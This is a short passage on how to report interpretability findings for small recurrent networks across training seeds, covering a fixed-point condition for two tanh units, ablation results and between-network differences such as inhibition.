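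A report can state which findings hold across training runs and at what level of description they hold. In the example, a researcher could report that the two units sustain their shared activity with a total weight of 2, and that removing this support destroys the memory in every run. A short calculation extends the result beyond these three seeds. Two equal tanh units can hold a steady nonzero value a only if a = tanh(sa), where s is the total weight. This requires s to be greater than 1 in any network of this form, whatever the connection between its units.

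The differences that determine how each network responds to a pulse in one channel belong in a report alongside the shared features, as do the inputs tested, the number of seeds and the kind of ablation. Network A's weights include inhibition between the units, which the task never requires but which becomes important as soon as the channels disagree.
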